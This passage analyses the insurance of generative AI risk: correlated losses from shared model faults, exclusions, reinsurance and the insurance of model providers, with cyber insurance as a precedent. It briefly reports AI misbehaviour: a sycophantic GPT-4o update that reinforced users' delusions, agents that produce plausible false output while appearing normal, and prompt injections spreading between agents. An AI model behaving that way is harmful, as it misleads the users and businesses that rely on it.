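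Nuclear insurers had other advantages that AI insurers lack. Their pool had a monopoly, so no rival could undercut it with a lower estimate of the risk. A reactor can also run for decades with much the same design. Finally, the inspectors' surcharges correlate with regulators' safety reports, whereas AI insurers have not yet shown that their assessments predict any similar measure of safety.

Trout also describes a clear failure in pricing terrorism cover. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra cost. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with risks they have identified, even when data are scarce, and badly with those they never considered. By that standard, a rough price for AI errors is probably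 safer for an insurer than silent coverage, for which it may have charged nothing.

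## What if one faulty model harms thousands of policyholders?

An insurer can charge every customer a fair price and still become insolvent if one cause produces losses for too many of them in the same year. This is accumulation risk. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world. With generative AI, the cause could be a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use.

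Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $1 million loss. It pays $10 million a year on average, whether or not the losses are connected, but connected losses can make its bad years much worse. The table shows the loss at the 99.5th percentile, which only one year in 200 should exceed. EU rules use the same percentile to decide how much capital an insurer must hold.

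| Case | Independent risk per policy | Shared fault | Expected yearly loss | Loss at the 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 1% | None | $10 million | About $19 million |
| All policies fail together | None | 1% chance, hits all 1,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Mixed | 0.76% | 0.6% chance, hits 400 | $10 million | Just over $400 million |
| Mixed, with a rarer fault | 0.84% | 0.4% chance, hits 400 | $10 million | About $19 million |

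In the first mixed case, independent losses average $7.6 million a year and the shared fault adds $2.4 million (0.6% of $400 million). Premiums of $20 million would cover a bad year in the independent case, but in the mixed case the insurer would need about $385 million more. If investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $38.5 million a year, nearly four times the $10 million in expected claims. A large insurer would need less extra capital, because the capital it holds against hurricanes can also back its AI policies. A small specialist has no such capital to draw on, and the 50% loading for accumulation in the retailer's premium would fall far short of the cost.

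Selling more policies helps only if the losses are independent. With 10,000 policies, the 99.5th-percentile loss in the independent case is about $127 million, or 1.3 times the expected loss, down from 1.9 times. In the first mixed case, it rises to about $4 billion, still 40 times the expected loss.

A fault with a 0.4% chance falls just outside a one-in-200 test, which is the only reason the last row looks as safe as the first. The average loss in the worst 0.5% of years would still be about $330 million. An insurer can't estimate the chance of a shared fault precisely enough to rely on a single percentile, which could be badly misleading. Its own claims record won't help much either, because an insurer facing a 0.6% yearly chance of the fault has a 94% chance of going ten years without it. During those years, its results will look slightly better than it expected.

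### How concentrated is AI use?

Trout and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the providers behind "over 80%" of business deployments. If an insurer's 1,000 customers matched the market and each used one provider, at least 267 would share a provider. For 400 to share one, as in the mixed case, a provider would need a 40% share, which is plausible.

Market share is only a rough guide to what would fail together. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same three providers. They also say that one provider's fault might not reach all its customers, because each provider sells several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

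The backup helps most in an outage, when the software can tell that the first model isn't responding, and much less when the model gives a wrong answer. Trout and colleagues point out elsewhere in their report that a failing agent often appears to be working normally while it produces plausible but false output, so nothing prompts the switch to the backup.

Businesses can also share a weakness without sharing a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. A flaw in a popular tool can also expose many businesses. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer records.

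A change in the law could have the same effect without any technical fault. If an appeal court made it much easier to win claims over harmful errors, the insurer's expected losses would rise at once for every similar customer. Trout and colleagues say that unpredicted shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability market close to collapse in the 1980s.

AI agents that interact with one another are the hardest case to model. Trout and colleagues compare them to trading algorithms that cause a sudden crash by reacting to each other, and estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

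### What would make a shared fault expensive?

In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a widely used model, to make it more agreeable. It withdrew the update a week later after many users found the model sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing people's delusions. Trout and colleagues cite this as a deliberate change that the provider later regretted.

Suppose a similar update made customer-service agents too willing to grant refunds. The retailer's agent handles about 38,500 conversations a week. If an extra 1% of them ended in a $50 refund that the retailer didn't owe, it would lose about $19,000 in a week. If each policy had a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing to this retailer or to 399 others with the same loss.

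If nobody noticed for ten weeks, however, each retailer would lose about $192,000. The insurer would owe each about $167,000, or $67 million to all 400. The cost of a shared fault therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts and what kind of errors it causes. A model that became too reluctant to grant refunds might cost retailers little at first, since many customers would give up or ask again.

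No faulty model appears to have caused an insured event on this scale so far. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could work against many AI systems at once, including prompt injections that spread from agent to agent, but Trout and colleagues report that none persisted or caused a major loss. They think fast patching is an underrated protection. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden fault has less time to build up claims than asbestos did. Frequent rebuilding can also introduce new faults, but those should be short-lived. A mild, unnoticed error shared across systems could already have caused losses at many businesses, each of which would have blamed its own system.

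### Low limits and upstream exclusions

Trout and colleagues say insurers currently manage accumulation with two "blunt (but effective) instruments": limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and exclusions for failures at the model provider.

A lower limit reduces the loss from a shared fault, but not relative to the insurer's expected claims. If the insurer in the mixed case cut its limit from $1 million to $250,000, the shared fault would cost $100 million instead of $400 million. Expected claims would also fall to a quarter, and presumably so would premiums. The insurer could do better by limiting how many customers it accepts on any one model, but with three dominant providers it can't spread them very far.

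An upstream exclusion removes coverage for losses that begin with a failure at the model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend one for accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable. It is much narrower than the general AI exclusions that insurers have been adding to ordinary policies.

Such an exclusion is hard to word, however. If a deployer's chatbot invents a refund rule, the falsehood came from the provider's model, so an exclusion for any "failure of an upstream model" could remove most of the cover the deployer bought. A better exclusion would apply only when the same failure affects many of the provider's customers, such as a large outage. But then a deployer's cover would depend on how many other customers had the same problem, which the deployer may be unable to find out.

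The exclusion also leaves the loss with the deployer, which could try to recover the money from the provider, but usually only up to the cap in their contract.

### Model error or deployer error?

As with other exclusions, it is usually the insurer that has to prove that an upstream exclusion applies. Suppose the model provider updates its model on 2 March, and on 3 March the retailer rewrites its agent's instructions. The rate of harmful errors then jumps from 0.2% to 3%. The insurer says that the update caused the jump, and the retailer says that its own new instructions did. (It is an odd dispute, in which the policyholder insists that the mistake was its own, because the policy covers its own mistakes.)

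With good records, an expert could rerun the same conversations under each combination of model and instructions. The results might follow any of these patterns.

| Combination | The update caused the jump | The new instructions caused it | The two changes caused it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old instructions | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| New model, old instructions | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
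| Old model, new instructions | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| New model, new instructions | 3% | 3% | 3% |

This requires a log of each conversation, the model version that answered it, the instructions in force at the time, and any documents or tools the agent used. A transcript alone isn't enough, because all three columns end with the same 3%. Trout and colleagues conclude that upstream exclusions can't be enforced without suitable logs.

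Logs may not settle the matter. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, nobody can run the tests in the first and third rows. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the expert would have to repeat the test many times. In the last column, an excluded cause and a covered cause combined to produce the loss, and neither would have done so alone. Courts disagree about who pays for such losses.

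A policyholder also has a reason not to keep detailed logs, because the logs could help its insurer refuse a claim. An insurer that wants this evidence therefore has to require logs in the policy and check before a loss that the policyholder is keeping them. This is easier with a software company than with a shop that rents its chatbot from a vendor and never sees a model version number.

### When many errors count as one loss

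An aggregation clause treats related claims as a single claim. Suppose the retailer's policy has a $25,000 deductible and pays up to $1 million for each claim, with a yearly maximum of $10 million. The agent makes the same false promise to 10,000 customers, and the retailer owes each $400.

If these count as 10,000 separate claims, each one is far below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one claim for $4 million, the insurer pays $1 million. The clause helps the retailer, but it would hurt a software vendor with the same policy and ten business customers that each lost $600,000. The vendor would receive $5.75 million if those claims were counted separately, but only $1 million if they were counted together.

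Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider specifying the unifying factor, which is what claims must have in common to count as one. For an AI error, this could be a single output, a faulty update or a version of the model. If the policy uses a vague phrase such as "the same originating cause", an insurer might argue that a model's general tendency to hallucinate is the originating cause of every false statement it makes, so that a year of unrelated errors is one loss. English courts have tended to read "cause" more broadly than "event" in these clauses, so the choice between the two words could be worth millions.

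The clause applies only within a single policy. It can stop one vendor from collecting the policy limit ten times, but it can't combine the losses of 400 policyholders who each have their own limit. To have those losses treated together, the insurer needs protection on its whole portfolio.

### How much can reinsurance absorb?

The insurer in the mixed case could buy reinsurance that pays up to $400 million once its losses from one event pass $25 million. If the shared fault costs it $405 million, it bears the first $25 million and the reinsurer pays the other $380 million. This time the insurer wants a broad reading of "one event" that covers all 400 losses from the faulty update. If the reinsurer persuades a court that they are 400 separate events of about $1 million each, none of them reaches $25 million and the insurer recovers nothing from the reinsurer.

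Hurricane reinsurance works partly because a storm in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, but a faulty model update can affect the provider's customers worldwide. A reinsurer that sold the same protection to ten such insurers could owe $3.8 billion for one update. It may not know this in advance if none of the insurers record which models their policyholders use.

There is little public evidence of how reinsurers handle the problem. Munich Re's right to pause a guarantee when the underlying model gets worse suggests it takes the risk seriously. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to track AI exposure across their portfolios and to commission catastrophe models, which estimate the losses from an imagined disaster. They ask for figures such as the one-in-100-year and one-in-250-year losses. A British parliamentary committee has called for similar work.

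These models would inevitably involve a lot of guesswork at first, but they could still help an insurer discover, for instance, that half the law firms it covers use the same research tool. Trout and colleagues also suggest ways to limit the damage from a shared fault, including protocols that reroute work when a provider fails and "circuit-breakers" that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave strangely. Someone would have to decide what counts as strange, and a false alarm could interrupt thousands of businesses.

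### Who insures the model providers?

The model providers carry some insurance, but much less than they might need. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with the help of the broker Aon. A person familiar with the policy said the figure was significantly lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from a series of multibillion-dollar legal claims.

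Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for model providers. In Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*, he says insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". He is describing the mixed case from the position of the provider's insurer, which might face a single policyholder that could owe money to thousands of customers.

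Anthropic has since made a similar point about itself in the document it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the US public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing discloses that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

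Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't later say they weren't warned, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that Anthropic hasn't found an insurer willing to cover one in full, though the press accounts don't give its policy limits.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports more concrete disclosures from the filing: Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the cost of its D&O cover is rising, and it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's losses with no maximum. The settlement concerned training data, but the indemnities could matter for errors. For example, if a provider promises many customers that it will pay when its output infringes copyright, one faulty model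 could trigger all of those promises at once.

Large companies often pay for some of their own losses. OpenAI has considered self-insurance, in which it would set aside investors' money, and has discussed a captive, which is an insurer owned by the business it insures. A captive keeps the money separate from the company's other spending and can buy reinsurance directly, but without reinsurance the company still bears the risk. If claims exceed the $1 billion held by a captive, for example, its owner has to find the rest, probably when investors are least willing to help.

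A captive also involves no outsider who has money at stake and might insist on safer practices. This is presumably why Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a pure captive, which insures only its owner.

### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers and reinsurers to cope, with some strain, with catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. Losses of $1 million at each of 20,000 insured businesses would total $20 billion. The market for affirmative AI cover is too small to produce such a loss today, although silent coverage in ordinary policies perhaps could. A faulty chatbot model is therefore more likely to bankrupt a specialist insurer than to overwhelm the industry. The proposals below mainly address worse events, such as an AI system disabling a power grid or helping someone make a biological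 weapon. Many of these scenarios involve deliberate misuse rather than error.

The first proposal is Trout's, which argues for a single specialist insurer to cover the few leading AI developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. This insurer would preferably be a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for US nuclear plants, employs engineers and inspects sites.

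A single insurer might also pay for safety work that no developer would fund alone. The Institute for Law & AI argues this by analogy with fire. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't paid for doing so, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An AI mutual could benefit in the same way from research that made all models less likely to fail.

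One objection to a mutual is that a handful of developers can't pool much risk. Five members that each put in $2 billion would have $10 billion, and an accident at one could cost more than that. The other four would then have to pay extra just as customers and investors were losing confidence in the whole industry. Members also compete fiercely and may not want to show a shared inspector how their models work. Trout doesn't expect a mutual to form without government pressure.

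Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $400 million, which is held in safe assets. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps what it needs to pay claims. Otherwise, investors get their money back at the end, with interest for taking the risk. If the disaster has a 0.6% chance of happening each year, investors' expected loss is $2.4 million a year. They would want more than that in interest, and at 5% the insurer would pay $20 million a year.

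An AI bond would need a trigger as clear as wind speed, which buyers of hurricane bonds can check. Hours of outage at a provider would be easy to measure, but harm from wrong answers would be harder and might take years of litigation to add up. Hurricane bonds also appeal to investors because storms have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall sharply, so investors who already owned those shares could lose money on both the shares and the bond, and would want a higher return.

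The third proposal is a government backstop, under which the state pays for losses above some threshold. Trout and colleagues point to the months after the September 11 attacks, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Major construction projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly until governments stepped in. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if a similar withdrawal helped cause a slowdown. That figure depends on assumptions about how insurers, investors and regulators would react, so it is better read as a scenario than a forecast.

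A backstop could make developers and their insurers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. Trout calls a version of this problem charity hazard, where a company that expects a bailout has less to fear from a disaster. Insurers would also gain from keeping the manageable layer of risk and the premiums for it. But a government might rescue a major AI company or its victims even without a backstop. If so, an explicit backstop could at least charge for the protection in advance and require safety inspections in return.

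## How did cyber risk become a separate kind of insurance?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance. Insurers first sold small specialist policies, then disputed what their older policies covered, and finally excluded cyber risk from the older policies while selling more specialist ones. Most of these steps were changes to contract wording, and several followed losses that insurers had never meant to cover.

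### Early policies and guessed prices

Steven Haase, an insurance agent, couldn't find an insurer for his internet security policy until he visited a friend who ran a division of AIG. The friend had orders to create a new product that year and offered to make Haase's. They launched it in Honolulu on 15 April 1997, as Wells reports in *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (2018). The broker Nancy James claims in *The First Internet Liability Insurance Policy* that a policy she placed in 1997 was the first. She built it from media cover after technology insurers turned her down.

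Insurers disagreed about what the main losses would be. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes three competing designs. Chubb's Leib Dodell expected claims over what firms published online, and AIG's Ty Sagalow wanted to cover income lost when attackers flooded a website with traffic. A team at the broker Marsh combined cover for downtime from hacking, fraud and viruses with some liability cover. The Marsh design is the closest to what businesses buy now.

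Sagalow's team priced an attack as a kind of fire. They asked technology managers how often a website would go down and for how long, and Sagalow later called the resulting price "a complete guess". AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover at a loss ratio of 11%, so the price was safe for the insurer. It may also have been far too high, or the large losses may not have occurred yet.

By 2007 more than half of US states had laws requiring businesses to tell people about a breach of their personal data. A breached firm now had to pay for letters and call centres even if nobody sued, and insurers could sell cover for those costs.

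### Did general liability cover data?

Many businesses claimed for computer losses under their existing property and liability policies. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers had suffered "physical damage" under a property policy when a power cut wiped their programming, though the machines still worked. In 2001, ISO changed its general liability form to say that electronic data is not tangible property. In 2004, it added an exclusion for lost or corrupted data.

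Those changes did not settle whether CGL policies covered data theft, because their list of personal and advertising injuries includes publishing material that violates someone's privacy. In April 2011 hackers took personal details from about 77 million accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits, and Sony wanted its general liability insurers to defend it. In *Zurich American v. Sony* (2014), a New York trial judge accepted that the theft amounted to publication, but held that the policy covered only publication by Sony, not by hackers. Sony appealed, and the parties settled in 2015 before the appeal court ruled.

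In *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare* (2016), a federal appeals court reached the opposite result. It held that an insurer had to defend a company that stored medical records and had left patients' files open to anyone with a search engine. The difference between the two cases matters for AI because the boiler firm with the libellous advertisement published the falsehood itself, which makes it more like Portal than Sony. An insurer that wants to avoid such a claim therefore needs an exclusion more than Zurich did.

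In May 2014 ISO introduced exclusions for injury arising from access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information. The exclusions also list costs that follow a breach, such as notifying customers and monitoring their credit, among the excluded losses. Two versions (CG 21 06 and CG 21 07) apply to both parts of the CGL policy, and a third (CG 21 08) applies only to the cover for personal and advertising injury. ISO's 2026 AI exclusions for CGL policies are divided the same way.

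Businesses that wanted cover for a breach increasingly had to buy it separately. North America accounts for about two thirds of the world's cyber premiums, and *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) attributes this to early breach laws and tighter wording in commercial policies. AI insurers also benefit from tighter wording but get little help from the law, because a business generally has no duty to tell customers that its chatbot misinformed them.

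### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017 hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies that had nothing to do with Ukraine's government and made their computers unusable. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. According to Woods and Wolff, insurance covered only $3 billion of this, and $300 million of that fell under policies that expressly covered cyber risk. The other 90% of the insured loss was "silent cyber", meaning it fell under policies that did not expressly cover cyber risk. Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of insured losses fell on silent property policies.

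The drug company Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers in a cyberattack and put its losses at $1.4 billion. It claimed under "all risks" property policies, which cover loss or damage from any cause they don't exclude. The insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, because the US and other governments had blamed Russia's military for the attack.

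A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, reasoning that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had kept the old wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeal court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required some military action, and that an attack on a company supplying accounting software to ordinary businesses didn't qualify, whether or not Russia was responsible. The state's supreme court agreed to hear the case, but in January 2024 Merck settled on undisclosed terms with the remaining insurers, which had about $700 million at stake.

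Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits, sued Zurich in Illinois for more than $100 million after the insurer relied on a similar exclusion. They settled in October 2022 without a verdict, also on undisclosed terms. "Silent cyber" is a slightly misleading name for this dispute, because Mondelez's property policy expressly covered damage to data from malicious code. It was unclear whether that cover still applied if the malware came from a state.

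### Affirm or exclude

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, consulted on silent cyber in November 2016, before NotPetya, and published its expectations in July 2017, about a week after the attack. Insurers had to assess cyber exposure in all their policies and reduce any they hadn't intended to take on. In January 2019 the PRA told them to produce plans for doing so. Currat and colleagues add that if an insurer includes cyber cover for no extra premium, the Bank expects its board to confirm that it has properly assessed the possible losses.

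Lloyd's went further in July 2019 and required every policy to state clearly whether it covered or excluded cyber risk (market bulletin Y5258). The rule applied to policies for damage to the policyholder's own property from January 2020, and to other classes in stages until July 2021. New exclusions in property policies left a gap in cover for physical damage caused by cyberattacks, and insurers then developed a separate product to fill it.

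Even standalone cyber policies needed limits, because a state-backed attack could hit thousands of policyholders at once. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers in bulletin Y5381 that, from March 2023, these policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies must also state whether the exclusion extends to computers outside the affected country and how the parties will decide whether a state was behind an attack.

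A claim like Merck's could depend on that last requirement. If a court found that NotPetya had seriously impaired Ukraine, a company in New Jersey might be covered under one Lloyd's policy but not another. Currat and colleagues cite insurance supervisors' warning that courts may not yet have tested the new wording.

The demands for clarity seem to have worked, though not completely. In the PRA's 2022 stress test, silent cover accounted for about 7% of insurers' gross losses in each of three cyber scenarios, well below its share in 2019. In Bermuda, half of insurance groups still reported some silent cyber exposure.

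### Premiums, ransomware and reinsurance

US state regulators have collected data on cyber premiums for long enough to show a full cycle of rising and falling prices. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' (NAIC) *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), and those for 2025 come from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). The figures include foreign insurers that sell surplus lines policies in the US.

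| Year | US cyber premiums | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07 billion | +21% |
| 2021 | $6.54 billion | +61% |
| 2022 | $9.69 billion | +48% |
| 2023 | $9.84 billion | +2% |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | −7% |
| 2025 | $9.46 billion | +3.5% |

Before 2019, cyber insurance looked very profitable. Regulatory filings showed that one insurer had reported no claims in three years, and that some insurers had guessed their prices or copied competitors. Then ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to unlock it, began attacking businesses of every size. By Woods and Wolff's figures, the typical loss ratio among the largest US cyber insurers rose from about a quarter in 2018 to about three quarters in 2021, and AIG's reached 131%. One insurer rebuilt its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020, but admitted that the new version came "from my understanding and not from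 real data".

Customers paid for the mistake through higher premiums. Among insurers based in the US, total premiums rose 75% in 2021 while the number of policies fell by almost 7%, so the average premium per policy rose by nearly 90%. Part of that increase may reflect a shift towards larger policies, but the growth in total premiums clearly didn't come from new customers.

Prices later fell. The NAIC cites an estimate that global rates had dropped 22% from their peak in mid-2022, and US rates fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026. Meanwhile, claims against US-based insurers rose 20% in 2025, to 56,323, and the loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%.

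The small increase in US cyber premiums in 2025 may not be real growth. US-based insurers wrote about $380 million more than in 2024, but Beazley alone reported an increase of about $386 million. The rating agency AM Best attributed Beazley's increase to business it had moved to the US from an offshore company, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Munich Re estimated that worldwide premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

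Cyber insurance is still partly sold as an addition to other business policies. These endorsements make up about 63% of US cyber policies but only 4% of premiums, an average of roughly $80 a year each. The NAIC sees two markets forming, one for specialist policies and one for small add-ons (Hemenway, 2026, *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*). AI cover may be dividing in the same way, as HSB adds it to small firms' policies while Armilla offers $25 million limits.

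Regulators often repeat that insurance covers only about 1% of global cyber losses, but estimates of those losses range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Insurers collect $16 billion in premiums, which could cover 1% of the lower estimate ($10 billion) but not 1% of the higher one (more than $100 billion). Uninsured losses are certainly large, but nobody knows their size to within a factor of ten.

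Reinsurers carry much of the cyber risk that insurers accept. Insurers passed on 40% of cyber premiums in 2020 and 46% by January 2021, and the NAIC cites a range of 50% to 65% worldwide for 2022, the latest year it gives. Most of this has been quota share reinsurance, in which the insurer and reinsurer split premiums and claims in a fixed proportion. If an insurer passes on half of a portfolio with $100 million in premiums and claims come to $80 million, it keeps $50 million in premiums and pays $40 million in claims. This let insurers grow quickly but made them dependent on a few reinsurers. The five largest have about 62% of the business, so if one or two withdrew, many insurers could be left short of capacity.

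Investors now take a little of the risk too. The first bond devoted to cyber catastrophes raised $45 million in 2023, and insurers placed more than $1.3 billion of such bonds in 2025.

### Cyber and AI, stage by stage

| Stage | Cyber | AI | How the mechanism differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated cover | 1997, for attacks and online publishing | 2018, for a model that misses a target | AI cover began with measured performance |
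| Disputes over older policies | From 2000 over lost data, from 2011 over stolen data | No court appears to have ruled on a generative AI exclusion | With AI, the policyholder's own system is usually the source |
| General liability exclusions | 2001, 2004 and 2014 | January 2026 | AI exclusions came before the main court fights |
| Large loss under silent cover | NotPetya, 2017 | None known | A shared model could do what shared software did |
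| Orders to affirm or exclude | Lloyd's, 2019 | No similar deadline so far | With AI, insurers have moved before regulators |
| Exclusions in the new policies | State-backed attacks, from 2023 | Failures at a model provider | Both target losses that hit many policyholders at once |

Lyons thinks AI is following cyber's pattern on a faster timeline. That is true measured from the first dedicated policy, since the data exclusions of 2014 came 17 years after AIG's launch and the AI exclusions came eight years after Munich Re's first guarantee. But ISO took about three years to respond to each of the Sony breach and the release of ChatGPT, so the drafters may not be working any faster. The bigger change is that they acted this time without waiting for a very large loss.

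Trout and colleagues want the PRA and Lloyd's to set a date for ending silent AI cover, as Lloyd's did for cyber. This would spare policyholders some unpleasant surprises. However, insurers that have to decide quickly, with little data, will often exclude the risk. In 2019, a cyber market with billions of dollars in premiums could already take up what property insurers dropped. The market for AI cover is much smaller, so a deadline this year could leave many policyholders whose cover is now uncertain with none. The issue also seems less urgent in the cyber market itself, where most policies don't yet exclude AI and Munich Re has said it sees no need for broad exclusions.

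Performance guarantees came after broad insurance policies for cyber risk, but before liability policies for AI. Security companies began offering them in 2014, when one promised hacked customers a refund and up to $250,000 of their costs, and about 20 vendors followed. Woods and Wolff call these warranties a side show because each covered only the attacks that one product was supposed to stop. A salesperson at a conference proudly told one of the two researchers that the company had never paid out. The broad cyber policies did better because they still applied when criminals switched from stealing data to ransomware. If AI insurance develops the same way, liability policies will outgrow performance guarantees.

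### Where the comparison fails

Generative AI errors can cause losses without an attacker. Cyber insurers pay for accidents too, and these made up a third of Allianz's large cyber claims in 2024, but crime is still the main source of their losses. Criminals look for gaps in defences, so a good result in last year's security test may mean little once they change tactics. A chatbot's mistakes, such as misstating refund rules, don't adapt to defences in this way, so its error rate on ordinary questions should be easier to measure than the chance of a ransomware attack, at least until somebody changes the model.

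AI losses also differ from cyber losses in their source. A factory whose property policy excludes cyberattacks still has the fire and flood cover it mainly wanted, but a broad AI exclusion can leave a professional firm's E&O policy covering very little. It may make more sense for insurers to include AI cover in E&O policies and reserve separate products for systems with a defined task, such as a refund agent.

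Trout and colleagues estimate that AI loss data lose their value in months, compared with years for cyber data, because models change so quickly. Cyber data could also become obsolete abruptly. In 2020, insurers found that a decade of breach claims were little help in understanding ransomware. Josephine Wolff, writing in Tufts Now, expects AI to be harder for insurers than cyber because it is more complex and changing more quickly.

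Cyber insurers guarded their claims data for years, and the large ones formed a company to pool it only in 2021, 24 years after AIG's first cyber policy. Trout and colleagues point out that a hallucination rate, unlike a record of how hackers got in, reveals no personal details and gives attackers nothing to use. AI insurers therefore have one advantage over cyber insurers, because they could share such figures almost immediately, while the figures are still useful.

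## Did cyber insurance make insured firms more secure?

Cyber insurers probably got many customers to install better security, particularly after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, but how many attacks this prevented is much less clear. Nobody seems to have run the ideal study, which would insure one of two similar groups of firms and count the breaches in both. Most of the evidence comes from insurers, brokers and companies that sell security products.

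### What an insurer can do

An insurer's simplest option is to refuse firms with weak security. If it turns away 20 of 100 applicants and they carry on as before, its customers are safer on average and its claims fall, but the total number of breaches stays the same because no firm has improved its security. Requiring a security control as a condition of cover does more to improve security, because some applicants will install it to get the policy.

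Discounts are a weaker incentive. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) put average premiums at $10,000 to $25,000, so even a 25% discount would save a typical customer at most $6,250 a year, which may not cover the cost of the security measures that earn it. Discounts can also arrive late. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025), traditional policies can offer a lower premium only at underwriting or renewal, so a firm that fixes a weakness in the second month of an annual policy waits most of a year for the benefit.

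While a policy is in force, many insurers scan the parts of a customer's network that are reachable from the internet and warn the customer about known flaws. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurers' Geneva Association, describes how the cyber insurer Coalition also runs decoy systems that attract criminals and reveal their new methods. Property insurers needed years of claims to learn that sprinklers reduced fire losses, but criminals can change tactics before a cyber insurer has enough claims to study. A warning helps only if someone acts on it, so Coalition also has a support centre that guides customers through repairs.

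After a breach, an insured firm can call a hotline and choose from a panel of forensic firms, lawyers and public relations advisers, often at prices the insurer has already negotiated. A fast response can greatly reduce the loss. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) gives the example of a manufacturer with 2,000 employees. An attack costs the manufacturer about €20,000 if it catches the intruder early, and about €20 million if the intruder takes control of the network and encrypts everything. The example illustrates how much early detection can save, but not how often an insurer's help prevents the larger loss.

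### How multi-factor authentication became a condition of cover

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so a thief can't log in with a stolen password alone. Cyber insurers were slow to ask about MFA. Romanosky and colleagues collected 235 sets of documents that insurers had filed in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. These contained 34 different security questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Most questionnaires covered technical protections such as firewalls and antivirus software, but two-factor authentication, a form of MFA, appeared less often. Only one included a question about how much the applicant spent on security.

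The questionnaires focused on how many personal records a firm held and how sensitive they were, which made sense when the main loss was the cost of a data breach. But ransomware can stop a factory that holds hardly any personal data, and after the losses of 2020 and 2021 insurers needed to know how easily criminals could get into a firm's systems. Cover was also expensive and harder to find, so a firm that objected to a new requirement had fewer other insurers to choose from. Trout and colleagues now list multi-factor authentication (MFA) among the minimum controls that cyber insurers broadly agree on.

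They also think that insurers could have got more firms to use MFA much earlier, and reduced the surge in ransomware, if reinsurers and supervisors had pressed for minimum requirements while prices were low. That is speculative, but MFA does protect a common way in. In Coalition's 2024 ransomware claims, criminals most often entered through remote-access tools, namely virtual private networks (45%) and remote desktop software (18%). MFA helps against stolen passwords but does little when criminals exploit a flaw in the software.

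Insurers were only one reason that multi-factor authentication (MFA) spread. Remote work, regulators and software suppliers also pushed firms to adopt it, and uninsured firms adopted it too.

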